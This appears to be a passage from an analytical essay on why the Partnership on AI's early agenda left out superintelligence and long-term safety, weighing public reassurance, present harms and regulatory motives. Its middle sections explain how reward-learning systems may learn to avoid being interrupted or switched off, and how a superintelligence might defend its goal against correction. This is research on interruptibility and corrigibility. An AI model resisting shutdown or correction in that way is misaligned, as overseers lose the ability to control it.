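The reading also tends to equate dislike of the public alarm with dislike of safety research, which the founders' record does not support. Suleyman complained that existential risk distracted people from "ethics and safety issues", so he thought safety, too, deserved more attention. According to The Wall Street Journal, DeepMind had also insisted on the ethics board Google promised when it bought the company, and the board was meant to cover safety too. Earlier in 2015, the DeepMind founders Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) had criticised both doomsday images in the media and predictions that human-level AI was just around the corner, in *General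 Purpose Learning Machines*. They thought human-level AI would take a generation of talented researchers, and welcomed the delay because it would give the field time to deal with "the many subtle safety and ethical questions that will arise".

Even Schmidt and Thrun called doomsday scenarios "worth thoughtful consideration", and cited Google's research on ensuring that people can always interrupt an AI system. This is a standard problem in long-term safety. A system that learns from rewards receives none while it is switched off, so it may learn to avoid being switched off unless its designers prevent this. Google was therefore researching how to control AI systems while its chairman told people not to panic. The founders' scepticism about the public debate cannot explain why the Partnership's first documents said so little about such research.

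People outside the companies also preferred to focus on nearer problems. Kambhampati, the president of AAAI, told NPR that he hoped the group would concentrate on current and short-term concerns rather than distant doomsday scenarios. On the day of Markoff's article, a panel at Stanford published a report on how AI might affect life in a typical North American city by 2030. It did not discuss the singularity. "It was a conscious decision not to give credence to this in the report," Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who helped write it, told the New York Times. Horvitz had funded the project behind the report, so he certainly knew people who had left the subject out on purpose.

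An explanation like Stone's from one of the Partnership's founders would settle the matter, but none is known to have given one. Horvitz said why he wanted an organisation, but not why its agenda omitted superintelligence or whether the five companies ever discussed including it. If they did, the most likely places to find evidence of it are the memorandum they were circulating in September 2016 and the drafts of the tenets they exchanged. According to Statt, the founders had already begun talks with OpenAI, which Musk was backing. That would be an odd step if they planned to make people forget about advanced AI.

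## The case that present harms deserved to come first

The founders may have left out superintelligence simply because present harms were more pressing, not to evade the subject. By 2016, AI systems were already making mistakes about people's health, loans and liberty, and nobody had a reliable way to find them. The five companies built much of the technology, and good practice would be easier to establish before hospitals and courts came to depend on it. Most experts thought superintelligence, if it was possible at all, was decades away.

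### What was already going wrong

Horvitz came close to making this argument in the week of the launch. He told Xconomy about systems "trained with data that might have hidden biases in it", which then produce biased results. He said the designers often don't realise this until someone points out a poor decision. He suggested that the Partnership might study how companies could find such biases, or pay outside researchers to study it.

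Horvitz's other example was a doctor whose software flags a patient as likely to return to hospital. The doctor will want to know why, but Horvitz said that the ability to explain a system's reasoning was "way behind" the system's ability to reason. Without an explanation, the doctor can only trust the warning or ignore it.

*There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016), a Nature article by Crawford and Calo, describes a hospital case that combines the two problems. A machine-learning system predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications, and it usually did well. But it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital automatically sent patients with asthma to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care, and the system learned from those records that they were at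 low risk. A doctor who saw only the final score might have missed the mistake, but would probably have spotted it if the rule had been visible.

The article also gave examples from outside medicine. In a 2013 study, Google searches for first names common among black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-records searches. Journalists at ProPublica found that algorithms widely used by American judges wrongly flagged black defendants as future offenders at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Chicago police used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that this made the police more likely to target certain people but did not reduce crime.

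None of these systems was near superintelligent. Crawford and Calo quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote that the real problem with computers is that they are "too stupid and they've already taken over the world".

### Critics with the same priorities

Crawford and Calo thought that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from cases like these. Their article, published about two weeks after the Partnership's launch, used the new organisation as an example of what they called "deploy and comply", in which companies take basic steps to avoid scrutiny. They warned that industry efforts "can prove inadequate" without enough critics and independent contributors, and that companies were still fairly free to test AI on the public. People who distrusted the companies and had no commercial motive could therefore reach much the same priorities as the founders.

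Crawford had made a more political argument that June in her New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat was perhaps an "artificially intelligent apex predator". People who already faced discrimination had more immediate worries. This is a weak argument about whether superintelligence is dangerous, because a danger can be real whoever worries about it. It better supports the view that researchers should study the harms of biased systems first, since the people harmed had little influence over research.

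Crawford also helped lead AI Now, a research initiative on the social effects of AI that later joined the Partnership. In July 2016 it brought 100 experts together with White House officials to discuss inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare, according to the AI Now Institute. The report that followed was explicitly about the "near-term". A year later, the *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) covered similar topics, including automation, bias, rights and governance.

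Crawford and Calo were not entirely independent of the founders. Crawford and Horvitz both worked for Microsoft's research division, and Calo sat on the Stanford panel, which was part of a project Horvitz had funded. Crawford and Calo had also helped to organise the White House's AI workshops, and Terah Lyons, who worked on AI policy there, later became the Partnership's executive director. Some of the agreement between the critics and the founders may have come from talking to one another. But Crawford and Calo's remarks about the Partnership make it unlikely that they were just repeating the industry's view.

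### How other documents treated advanced AI

If companies alone had neglected superintelligence, academics and governments would probably have given it more space. Several groups published documents on the future of AI within a few months of the Partnership's launch, which makes a comparison possible.

| Document | Date | Advanced AI | Weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford's One Hundred Year Study | September 2016 | Singularity deliberately left out | Left out |
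| AI Now's first report | 2016 | Outside its near-term subject | Not one of its four themes |
| White House report | October 2016 | Short discussion, with a call for longer-term research | One section |
| IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* | December 2016 | One of eight chapters | One of eight chapters |
| Asilomar principles | January 2017 | Five of 23 principles | One principle |
| Partnership's tenets, goals and pillars | September 2016 to May 2017 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

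The Stanford study, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), is the closest match to the Partnership. Its panel of seventeen, most of them academics, wrote about eight areas of ordinary life, including transport, healthcare, education and employment, and, as Stone acknowledged, deliberately left out the singularity. The panel reassured readers that AI was not "an imminent threat to humankind", but this did not rule out a later threat.

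The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report, gave the most careful defence of putting present harms first. It concluded that fears of superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", because the government should do "almost exactly the same" things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It argued that the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to address the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems while also funding research on more capable ones. It added that fairness and safety were related technical problems, since in both cases engineers try to prevent unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that they have succeeded.

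If that reasoning is right, an agenda about bias and medical software also helps people prepare for more powerful systems. But the government explained why it was putting long-term safety second and still recommended some research, while the Partnership did neither.

The government, like the Partnership's founders, faced suspicion that it was playing down AI. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected that the report likened AI's promise to that of mobile computing, and argued that the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison. He suspected that the officials knew this and had chosen the milder comparison "to avoid alarming the public", but he offered no direct evidence.

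In 2016 the IEEE, a professional organisation of engineers with over 400,000 members, published *Ethically Aligned Design* as a draft for public comment. More than a hundred experts contributed to the draft, and its chapter on general AI and superintelligence takes up seven of about eighty pages. *Ethically Aligned Design* warns that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, and that adding safety to such systems afterwards "may be difficult". The IEEE kept the chapter in the second version a year later (contents list at Explore AI Ethics, 2017).

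The IEEE's example also bears on the theory that the founders avoided superintelligence to calm people. Newman's (2017) presentation about the IEEE project, *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, listed "diminishing fear in the process" among the reasons for starting it. The IEEE therefore wanted to reduce fear too, but it still published a chapter on superintelligence, so a wish to reassure the public did not require avoiding the subject.

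The Future of Life Institute organised the conference that produced the 23 Asilomar principles. Participants discussed in small groups which principles they could all accept, according to the institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The last five principles deal with longer-term issues. One is that catastrophic or existential risks need planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". The institute exists to work on such risks, so the range of people who accepted this principle is more informative than its inclusion. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* lists Anthony Romero, executive director of the ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, among the signatories. Romero evidently did not think this principle would get in the way of work on rights.

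Putting current problems first was therefore normal. The Future of Life Institute reported that many speakers at the White House workshops also wanted to concentrate on short-term concerns. Saying nothing at all about advanced AI was less usual, although the Stanford panel came close and AI Now had limited its subject in advance. Lack of space is a poor excuse, because the Asilomar principles, which cover advanced AI, are only 646 words long.

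The weapons column is another problem for the urgency argument. Autonomous weapons were a current concern, and the White House, the IEEE and the Asilomar participants all discussed them. If the founders had chosen subjects purely by urgency, they would have had good reason to include weapons. The Stanford panel said military uses were outside its scope and expertise. That explanation is less convincing for the Partnership, whose organisers had reportedly discussed warfare before the launch.

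### Hagendorff's count

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff made a larger comparison, recording which issues 21 sets of guidelines covered. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appear in 17 of them. Safety, which he combined with cybersecurity, appears in 15, and the future of employment in eight. A later version with 22 guidelines gives similar results, with fairness in 82% and safety in 73%, according to a summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*.

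Hagendorff also labelled each document by the kind of organisation behind it, so we can compare industry with academia:

| Issue | Industry (8 documents) | Science (8 documents) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 |
| Safety and cybersecurity | 6 | 4 |

Safety was, if anything, more common in the industry documents. The numbers are small, and Hagendorff counted both versions of the IEEE's document as industry, but they are not evidence that companies emphasised ethics to avoid safety. He marked the Partnership, but none of AI Now's three reports, as covering safety. But by his count, each of those reports covered more issues overall than the Partnership did.

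The category is too wide to show more than that, since a promise to protect customers' data from hackers would count the same as a plan to control a superintelligence.

Hagendorff's coding of the Partnership is also questionable. He credited it with eight issues: privacy, accountability, fairness, safety, the common good, social cohesion, public awareness and employment. He did not credit it with explainability or openness, although the seventh tenet is about making AI systems understandable and interpretable, and openness is in the eighth. Employment is not in the tenets. He gave the length of the text as 1,481 words, far more than the tenets contain, so he had probably included the pillars. If so, the missing mark for transparency is even stranger, because one pillar has "transparent" in its name.

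His statement that no guideline discussed existential threats is wrong. His sample included the Asilomar principles, the White House report and the IEEE's document, all of which discussed the dangers of advanced AI. The Partnership's silence was therefore less typical than his review suggests.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

Crawford's complaint also rests on the assumption that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this assumption in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

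In each experiment, some participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

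The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points.

One result did suggest distraction, as participants in the second experiment who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Overall, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

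This is good evidence against a simple version of Crawford's claim, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about discrimination. But her complaint was partly about institutions. She wrote that warnings about superintelligence had attracted "millions of dollars" and led to many conferences. A person can easily worry about two things, but an organisation that spends a grant on one project cannot spend it on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far when it concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

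Hoes and Gilardi also tested only whether talk of existential risk crowds out attention to present harms. Critics of the Partnership would ask the reverse, whether an agenda full of present harms leaves too little room for long-term safety, and the experiments did not test that.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, questions most versions of the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from current harms. It allows that such talk could distract them if it were very abstract, dealt only with future systems and explicitly played down current harms. By the same reasoning, an agenda about current harms is more likely to draw attention away from future ones if its supporters also tell people not to worry about the future.

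The Partnership's documents did not argue that present harms deserved to come first, but Horvitz, one of its founders, sometimes did. *Forget killer robots* (Junn, 2017) quoted him as saying that long-term questions about AI were getting "way too much attention right now". He was more worried that governments would use AI for propaganda, which he called "a much bigger concern and much nearer term". This supports the view that he sincerely thought present dangers were worse, especially since manipulation on social media was an awkward subject for Facebook, another founder. But he said it more than a year after the launch, and he was talking about public debate rather than the Partnership's agenda.

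### Urgency and preparation

Someone can be right about which problems are urgent and still start too late on the others. When to start work on a danger depends on how far off it is and how long the preparation takes. If a danger is 24 years away and the research needed to prevent it takes 20, the work has to start within four years, even if other problems are more pressing today.

The 24 years come from a survey cited in the White House report, in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040. Officials considered human-level AI very unlikely within 20 years, a forecast that now looks far too confident. Nobody knew how long the safety research would take, which was a reason to begin early. In a response to the White House that MIRI excerpted, Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI argued that public funding would let researchers work on alignment early,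 instead of reacting after serious problems had occurred.

There was also useful work to do at the time. In its own response, Bostrom's institute listed four "shovel ready" topics:

- how to keep a system behaving as intended when people can rarely check its work
- how to remove a system's incentive to resist interruption
- how to stop a system from earning its reward through unwanted shortcuts
- how to infer what people want from imperfect evidence

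Researchers could study all four in simple systems, without waiting for a superintelligence. This weakens the argument that the subject was too speculative to include.

Defenders of the Partnership can reply that MIRI, OpenAI and Bostrom's institute were already working on long-term safety, while no comparable organisation brought the large companies together to discuss bias. A new nonprofit with limited staff could reasonably concentrate on that gap. Huw Price, a former academic director of CSER, argued against dividing the work so strictly in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He asked why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them, and recommended a joined-up approach to avoid "inefficient specialisation".

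Price's objection has some merit in the Partnership's case. The Partnership's main advantage was regular contact between large companies with leading AI laboratories, which outside research groups could not easily provide. This contact was as useful for discussing how to control future systems as for comparing ways to detect bias. The founders could have kept present harms at the top of the agenda and added a small working group on advanced AI without taking much away from the other work.

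## The case that the agenda left room for long-term safety

The Partnership had no working group on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Researchers who studied those risks had the most reason to object, but several of them welcomed the Partnership, which suggests that its agenda left room for their work. Much research on long-term safety consists of getting ordinary learning systems to follow instructions, accept correction and cope with unfamiliar situations. An agenda that covered the safety of medical software and self-driving cars could include that research without mentioning superintelligence.

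### The first welcomes

On 29 September 2016, the day after the launch, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published a statement in which its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, "strongly" welcomed the Partnership. He praised DeepMind's tools for doctors and Microsoft's work on cancer, then listed three difficulties: bias in algorithms and their data, understanding how algorithms work and where they fail, and the effect of AI on jobs. He then turned to the longer term, where he thought it "prudent to think carefully" about safe development and the risks of more advanced systems, but he didn't mention superintelligence or extinction.

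Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the companies' research leaders were among the people best placed to think about these questions long term, because they had "unique insights into where the field will be in ten years' time". He was politely asking for such thinking, and did not claim that the Partnership had already agreed to do it.

But he put bias and jobs first even though he headed a centre for existential risk, so the founders' doing the same does not show that they were indifferent to long-term safety. Unlike the founders, however, he went on to the long term in the next sentence.

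The Future of Life Institute's notice appeared the same day, under a headline about companies joining forces to "Keep AI Safe". In it, Conn mostly quoted the press release and the founders, and did not mention superintelligence. She explained that Bostrom gave his endorsement after the Partnership "reached out" to people in the field for feedback, and she printed his reply next to one from Vicki Hanson, president of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists.

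Bostrom was responding to a request for comment, and he called the creation of a forum encouraging, not the contents of its agenda. He expected AI to transform society "over the coming years and decades", a period that could include both superintelligence and driverless taxis. He presumably saw some value in the project, since he could have declined to comment, but his reply doesn't show that he thought it covered the risks he had written about.

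### The Future of Humanity Institute and the off switch

Bostrom's own Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) made a larger commitment when it joined in May 2017 and chose to work on the safety-critical pillar. The institute said Bostrom was "delighted" to be expanding its "industry and nonprofit collaborations on AI safety". The Oxford Martin School's headline, *FHI joins leading tech firms in AI safety mission* (2017), also presented safety as the purpose of joining.

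As an example of earlier collaboration, the institute mentioned its papers with DeepMind about systems that people can interrupt. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the institute wrote the main one and presented it at a machine-learning conference in June 2016. It is probably the best guide to the kind of work the institute hoped to do under the pillar.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, showed that whether a system learns to avoid interruption depends on how it learns. Many systems that learn from rewards keep an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total future reward they can expect from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, the system receives a reward *r*, finds itself in a new situation *s′*, and moves its old estimate towards a target. Two standard methods use different targets:

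- Q-learning uses *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*), where the maximum is over all the actions available next.
- Sarsa uses *r* + γ *Q*(*s′*, *a′*), where *a′* is the action the system actually takes next.

The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If an operator interrupts the system by overriding its next action, Sarsa includes the forced action in the target, so the system gradually lowers the value it assigns to situations where people tend to interrupt it and learns to avoid them. With Q-learning, the target depends on the best available action, whether or not the operator lets the system take it, so the interruption does not teach the system to avoid people.

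Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They also showed that designers could make even an ideal learner that no real computer could run safely interruptible in a very wide range of environments.

The same result is useful for present and future systems. Ó hÉigeartaigh noted in his welcome that DeepMind had used a version of its Atari-playing program, which is based on Q-learning, to save energy in Google's servers. The proof concerns basic Q-learning, not DeepMind's neural-network version. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) connected the work to corrigibility, the property of a system that helps its operators correct or replace it. The main concern about a superintelligent system with a badly chosen goal is that it might defend that goal against any attempt to change it.

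This is good evidence that a company and an institute worried about superintelligence could work together on control without arguing about extinction. But they wrote the paper before the Partnership existed, so the institute evidently did not need the Partnership to work with DeepMind. Membership might still have brought the institute into contact with Facebook, Amazon and others.

### Horvitz on losing control

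Horvitz had been thinking about AI's long-term future for longer than the Partnership's other public representatives, as far as their records show, so his writings are a good place to look for signs that the founders left room for the subject on purpose.

His AAAI study of 2008 and 2009 included long-term safety. The panel's terms of reference, posted by AAAI, covered the prospect of systems reaching or surpassing human intelligence. One of the panel's three subgroups considered the pace of progress and the possible loss of control. The other two dealt with shorter-term problems and with law and ethics.

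The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) described "overall skepticism" about large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The panellists still agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could estimate how likely one was.

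However, the first subgroup also recommended telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". This fairly accurately describes the Partnership's agenda seven years later. The study therefore supports the theory that the founders wanted to calm people at least as well as it supports the theory that they left room for long-term safety.

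Five years later Horvitz wrote a framing memo for the long-running Stanford project he was funding. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) lists 18 possible topics, including "Loss of control of AI systems". He asked how such a loss might happen and how people could make it less likely, adding that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". Under a separate topic, safety and autonomy, he suggested research on proving limits to a system's behaviour and on systems that ask people for help when they don't know enough to act. He wrote that progress there would have implications for concerns about loss of control.

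So Horvitz had linked ordinary safety research to the control of very capable systems two years before the Partnership's launch. But the memo also makes the Partnership's silence on loss of control harder to explain, because he had already given the subject a calm paragraph of its own in an agenda that also covered privacy and jobs. He may have thought Stanford was the right place for it, although the first Stanford panel left out the singularity too.

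Horvitz returned to the link in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz 2015), written with Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI. They urged computer scientists to study every way of losing control of machine intelligence, even if they judged the risks to be "very small and far in the future". "More importantly", they wrote, researchers should concentrate on five nearer risks: software bugs, cyberattacks, misinterpreted instructions, confused handovers between people and machines, and effects on jobs and wealth.

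They illustrated the third risk with a self-driving car that drives at 125 miles per hour because its passenger told it to reach the airport as quickly as possible. They thought many stories about uncontrollable superintelligences were variations on this mistake. If they were right, teaching a car to work out what its passenger wants is also a small step towards controlling a far more powerful system. They did not expect such a system soon, and argued that an intelligence explosion conflicted with known limits on computation. In the same year, Horvitz told the BBC that he "fundamentally" didn't think people would lose control of AI.

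### The testimony and the editorial

Horvitz testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 November 2016, two months after the launch. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) listed him as the Partnership's interim co-chair, but he told the senators that he was speaking for Microsoft. His testimony therefore shows what one founder thought rather than the Partnership's policy.

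The written version, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), covered seven challenges, including jobs, bias, manipulation and privacy. Safety came second and took up 18 sentences. In one of them, Horvitz called for careful study of how learning systems might take "costly, unintended actions" and cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in a footnote. That paper (Amodei et al., 2016) turned worries about uncontrolled AI into research problems about accidents in machine learning.

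In another of the 18 sentences, Horvitz mentioned fears that "smart systems" might modify themselves. He said this and the other concerns he had listed gave directions for research, but he described no research on self-modification. He spent most of the passage on proving and monitoring how systems behave, designing them to fail safely, preparing them for unforeseen situations, and sharing control between people and machines. Some of these methods could help with much more capable systems, but his examples were vehicles, surgical assistants and weapons.

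His editorial for *Science* in July 2017 was more direct. Three of its 27 sentences are about superintelligence. In the first he compared the fear of it to old stories, but in the other two he proposed conversations to "bridge differences of opinion about the possibilities of superintelligence and malevolent AI", and suggested working out how AI might develop and involving engineers who specialise in software verification, security and failsafe design.

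The Partnership would have been a natural host for those conversations, since Bostrom's institute had joined two months earlier. Horvitz mentioned the Partnership in his next paragraph, among several projects he called good news. But he described its purpose as recommending best practices for building and using AI, and did not suggest that it take up the disagreement over superintelligence.

A Data & Society notice for one of his talks comes closer to linking the Partnership with long-term safety. It listed five concerns about AI, ending with "runaway AI", and named the Partnership as one of the efforts to address concerns. But the notice is a short advertisement, and it doesn't match particular concerns to particular organisations.

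Horvitz's position changed little between 2009 and 2017. He thought loss of control was unlikely but deserved some study, and that other problems mattered more. Someone with those views could easily have left the agenda open to long-term safety on purpose while expecting very little of the Partnership's work to be about it.

### Shared problems, different priorities

The general argument for combining the two kinds of work came later. In 2019 Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had signed the Cambridge welcome, and Stephen Cave published "Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI" in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to CSER, they argued that dividing the debate into two camps was a mistake and that the connections between them deserved more attention. Near-term and long-term researchers often face versions of the same problem, so methods developed by one group can be useful to the other.

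Prunkl and Whittlestone quote definitions on which near-term challenges are "immediate or imminent" and involve "fairly clear players and parameters", while long-term concerns are "less certain". By these definitions, a long-term problem can become a near-term one as AI improves and people understand the problem better.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had made a similar case about a week after the launch, without mentioning the Partnership. Baum (2016) compared a drone meant to kill terrorists that also kills civilians with a superintelligence meant to trade shares that physically attacks people. In both cases, a machine causes harm as a side effect of pursuing another goal, and engineers do not yet know how to prevent such side effects in general. He thought better professional norms and government policy would also help with both.

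Near-term work overlaps with long-term safety, but unevenly. A method that shows why a program recommends refusing parole might one day help engineers discover what goal a much more capable system is pursuing, but it might fail if that system could hide its reasoning, which a parole program cannot. Research on retraining workers has even less to do with controlling advanced AI. Of the Partnership's seven pillars, the argument applies best to safety-critical AI, the transparency part of the fairness pillar, and collaboration between people and machines.

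People can also accept the overlap and still disagree about what to do first. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), a paper on AI policy, lists several reasons. Some people expect today's problems to have few lasting effects, or expect larger trends to outweigh those effects. Others doubt that present work can influence policy on future systems, which may be built quite differently. The paper suggests that current research and policy may stay useful for longer than these people assume.

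There was also a tactical reason to welcome a near-term agenda. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, observed that it would often be "advantageous to emphasize near-term AI", because researchers and policymakers were more interested in it. He also quoted the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wrote that his colleagues avoided work on advanced AI for fear of "losing our respectability". Someone worried about superintelligence might therefore praise the Partnership to gain access to the companies' researchers, even if they privately thought its agenda was too narrow.

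Nobody has produced evidence that Bostrom or Ó hÉigeartaigh reasoned this way. Ó hÉigeartaigh's later article suggests that he believed in the overlap, so his welcome was probably more than courtesy. But he also wanted the companies to think about the long term, and praising them was a sensible way to start asking them to do so.

An organisation can put present harms first and still be explicit about long-term risks. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) states that the group, which works on current problems, takes long-term risks seriously, even though it thinks superintelligence gets too much attention. The Partnership's tenets and pillars contained no such statement, so members who cared about long-term safety had to interpret a pillar about hospitals and transport as covering it. Even the Future of Humanity Institute, which publicly interpreted the pillar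 that way, announced no project, budget or deadline when it joined.

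## The case that the aim was to avoid regulation

The founders may have cared less about which risks the Partnership worked on than about who would make the rules. They offered research, discussion and voluntary good practice, none of which could oblige a company to do anything. If governments accepted that as enough, the companies would escape binding law, whether the subject was biased software or superintelligence. Critics call this ethics washing, which means adopting the language of ethics to gain credibility without changing conduct.

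### What the companies said in 2016

Before the Partnership had a name, Markoff reported that concern about regulation was a motive for creating it. In the New York Times article reposted by Stanford University, he wrote that a main concern in the industry "would be if regulators jumped in to create rules" for its work on AI. The companies were therefore trying to design "a self-policing organization", although it was not yet clear how this would work.

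Markoff did not attribute either statement. He explicitly credited his four sources in the group only with the general aim of making AI research benefit people. They may also have told him about the regulatory motive, or he may have inferred it. Statt also wrote in his launch report that regulation was "looming" and might slow AI down. This came right after Horvitz's remark about anxiety, but Statt did not say that Horvitz had raised it.

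People who spoke on the record were milder. David Kenny, the general manager of IBM's Watson division, told Markoff that there was "a role for government", but that policies often "lag the technologies". Horvitz said the Partnership was open to working with public agencies. Stone, the computer scientist on the Stanford panel, said he and his colleagues were not against all regulation. The panel had argued that rules for AI in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ from field to field. This argument allows strict rules on self-driving cars or medical software, so someone could accept it without wanting to protect the companies.

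At the launch four weeks later, the founders said that the Partnership would neither regulate its members nor lobby governments. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory, because a company that wants to convince legislators that a law is unnecessary usually needs to show them a working substitute. In American finance, for example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by the industry, oversees brokers and can fine or expel them. AI companies began planning something similar ten years after the Partnership's launch. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the three companies were working on a body modelled on FINRA, an idea that came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

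A subtler version of the argument is still plausible, because companies can gain from looking responsible even if they offer no substitute for law. Politicians may feel less urgency to act if universities and civil-rights groups are already discussing the problem with the companies. The statements from 2016 don't show whether the founders were counting on this. There is better evidence from 2018, when the Partnership tried to influence how California applied a new law.

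### The California bail statement

The law, Senate Bill 10 (S.B. 10), would end cash bail and have courts use risk-assessment tools to help decide whom to hold in jail before trial. These statistical models use facts such as a defendant's age and criminal record to estimate the chance that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The law also required the Judicial Council of California, which makes rules for the state's courts, to address implicit bias in the tools.

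In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame described the Partnership's involvement. Ochigame took part in these events, having spent 14 months as a graduate student researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, which was a member of the Partnership. Ochigame left in August 2019, after Ito apologised over his financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Ochigame had also volunteered for Critical Resistance, a prison-abolition group that opposed the tools. These are reasons to expect a hostile account, but Ochigame disclosed them and quoted internal emails at length.

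In November 2018, by this account, the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the Judicial Council, writing that there was "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame thought this contradicted the Partnership's claim that it was not a lobbying organisation, while admitting that it might not meet the legal definition of lobbying. Lyons had told Congress that the Partnership was "a resource to policymakers", and comments to a court body fit that description reasonably well.

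The next month, Ochigame and three colleagues objected to the draft. Their research had led them to oppose risk assessment tools altogether, even with technical changes that would supposedly make them fair. One colleague wrote that the draft seemed to "validate the use of" risk assessment by presenting its faults as technical problems that better data could fix. Another complained that the ACLU, MIT and other nonprofit members gave the Partnership legitimacy but had no power in it. This was formally an exaggeration, because nonprofits had seats on the board, but a board seat did not let a member rewrite a staff document.

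The staff changed the final version to note that many experts thought courts could never justly detain someone based on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession" that was easy to make, because none of the major firms in the Partnership sold tools that produced such scores. But all five founding companies were active in the much larger facial recognition market.

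Ochigame and the others urged Ito to leave the Partnership, and one of them suggested spending the money on groups that did more about criminal justice. Ito kept the Media Lab in the Partnership but shared part of their complaint. When David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, proposed a body like FINRA for search and social media companies, Ito replied that industry groups did not represent civil society well. He complained that people in the Partnership "water down stuff we try to say" against tools such as risk scores.

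In January 2019, Ito, Ochigame and their colleagues met Suleyman. According to Ochigame, Ito and Suleyman discussed how AI ethics had become a form of "whitewashing", and both said their initial intentions had been better. Neither man responded to The Intercept's requests for comment.

This would be a remarkable admission from a founding co-chair, but Ochigame puts only one word of it in quotation marks and doesn't say clearly which of the two men used it. They were also talking about AI ethics in general, not only the Partnership. Ito's message before the meeting is firmer evidence, because Ochigame quotes it directly. In it, Ito recalled that Suleyman had meant the Partnership to be "much more substantive", and thought it was "just taking the trajectory that these things take". Ito's recollection agrees with what Suleyman wrote at the launch about the need for "new models of open collaboration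 and accountability".

If Ito was right, the Partnership grew weaker over time, and Suleyman, at least, had not intended that. Ochigame connects the companies' interest in ethics with growing demands for legal limits, but five companies created the Partnership in 2016, and the scandals in the article, such as Facebook's breach of users' data and Google's contract with the Pentagon, came to light in 2018. The account is therefore better evidence of how the Partnership behaved under pressure than of why the companies created it.

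### What the Partnership published

The Partnership's work on S.B. 10 grew into a national study, the *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, published on 26 April 2019. Between 30 and 40 member organisations contributed text or suggestions. The report is much more critical of the tools than Ochigame's article suggests. It lists ten requirements, and the Partnership did not believe any existing tool would meet properly set standards on all of them.

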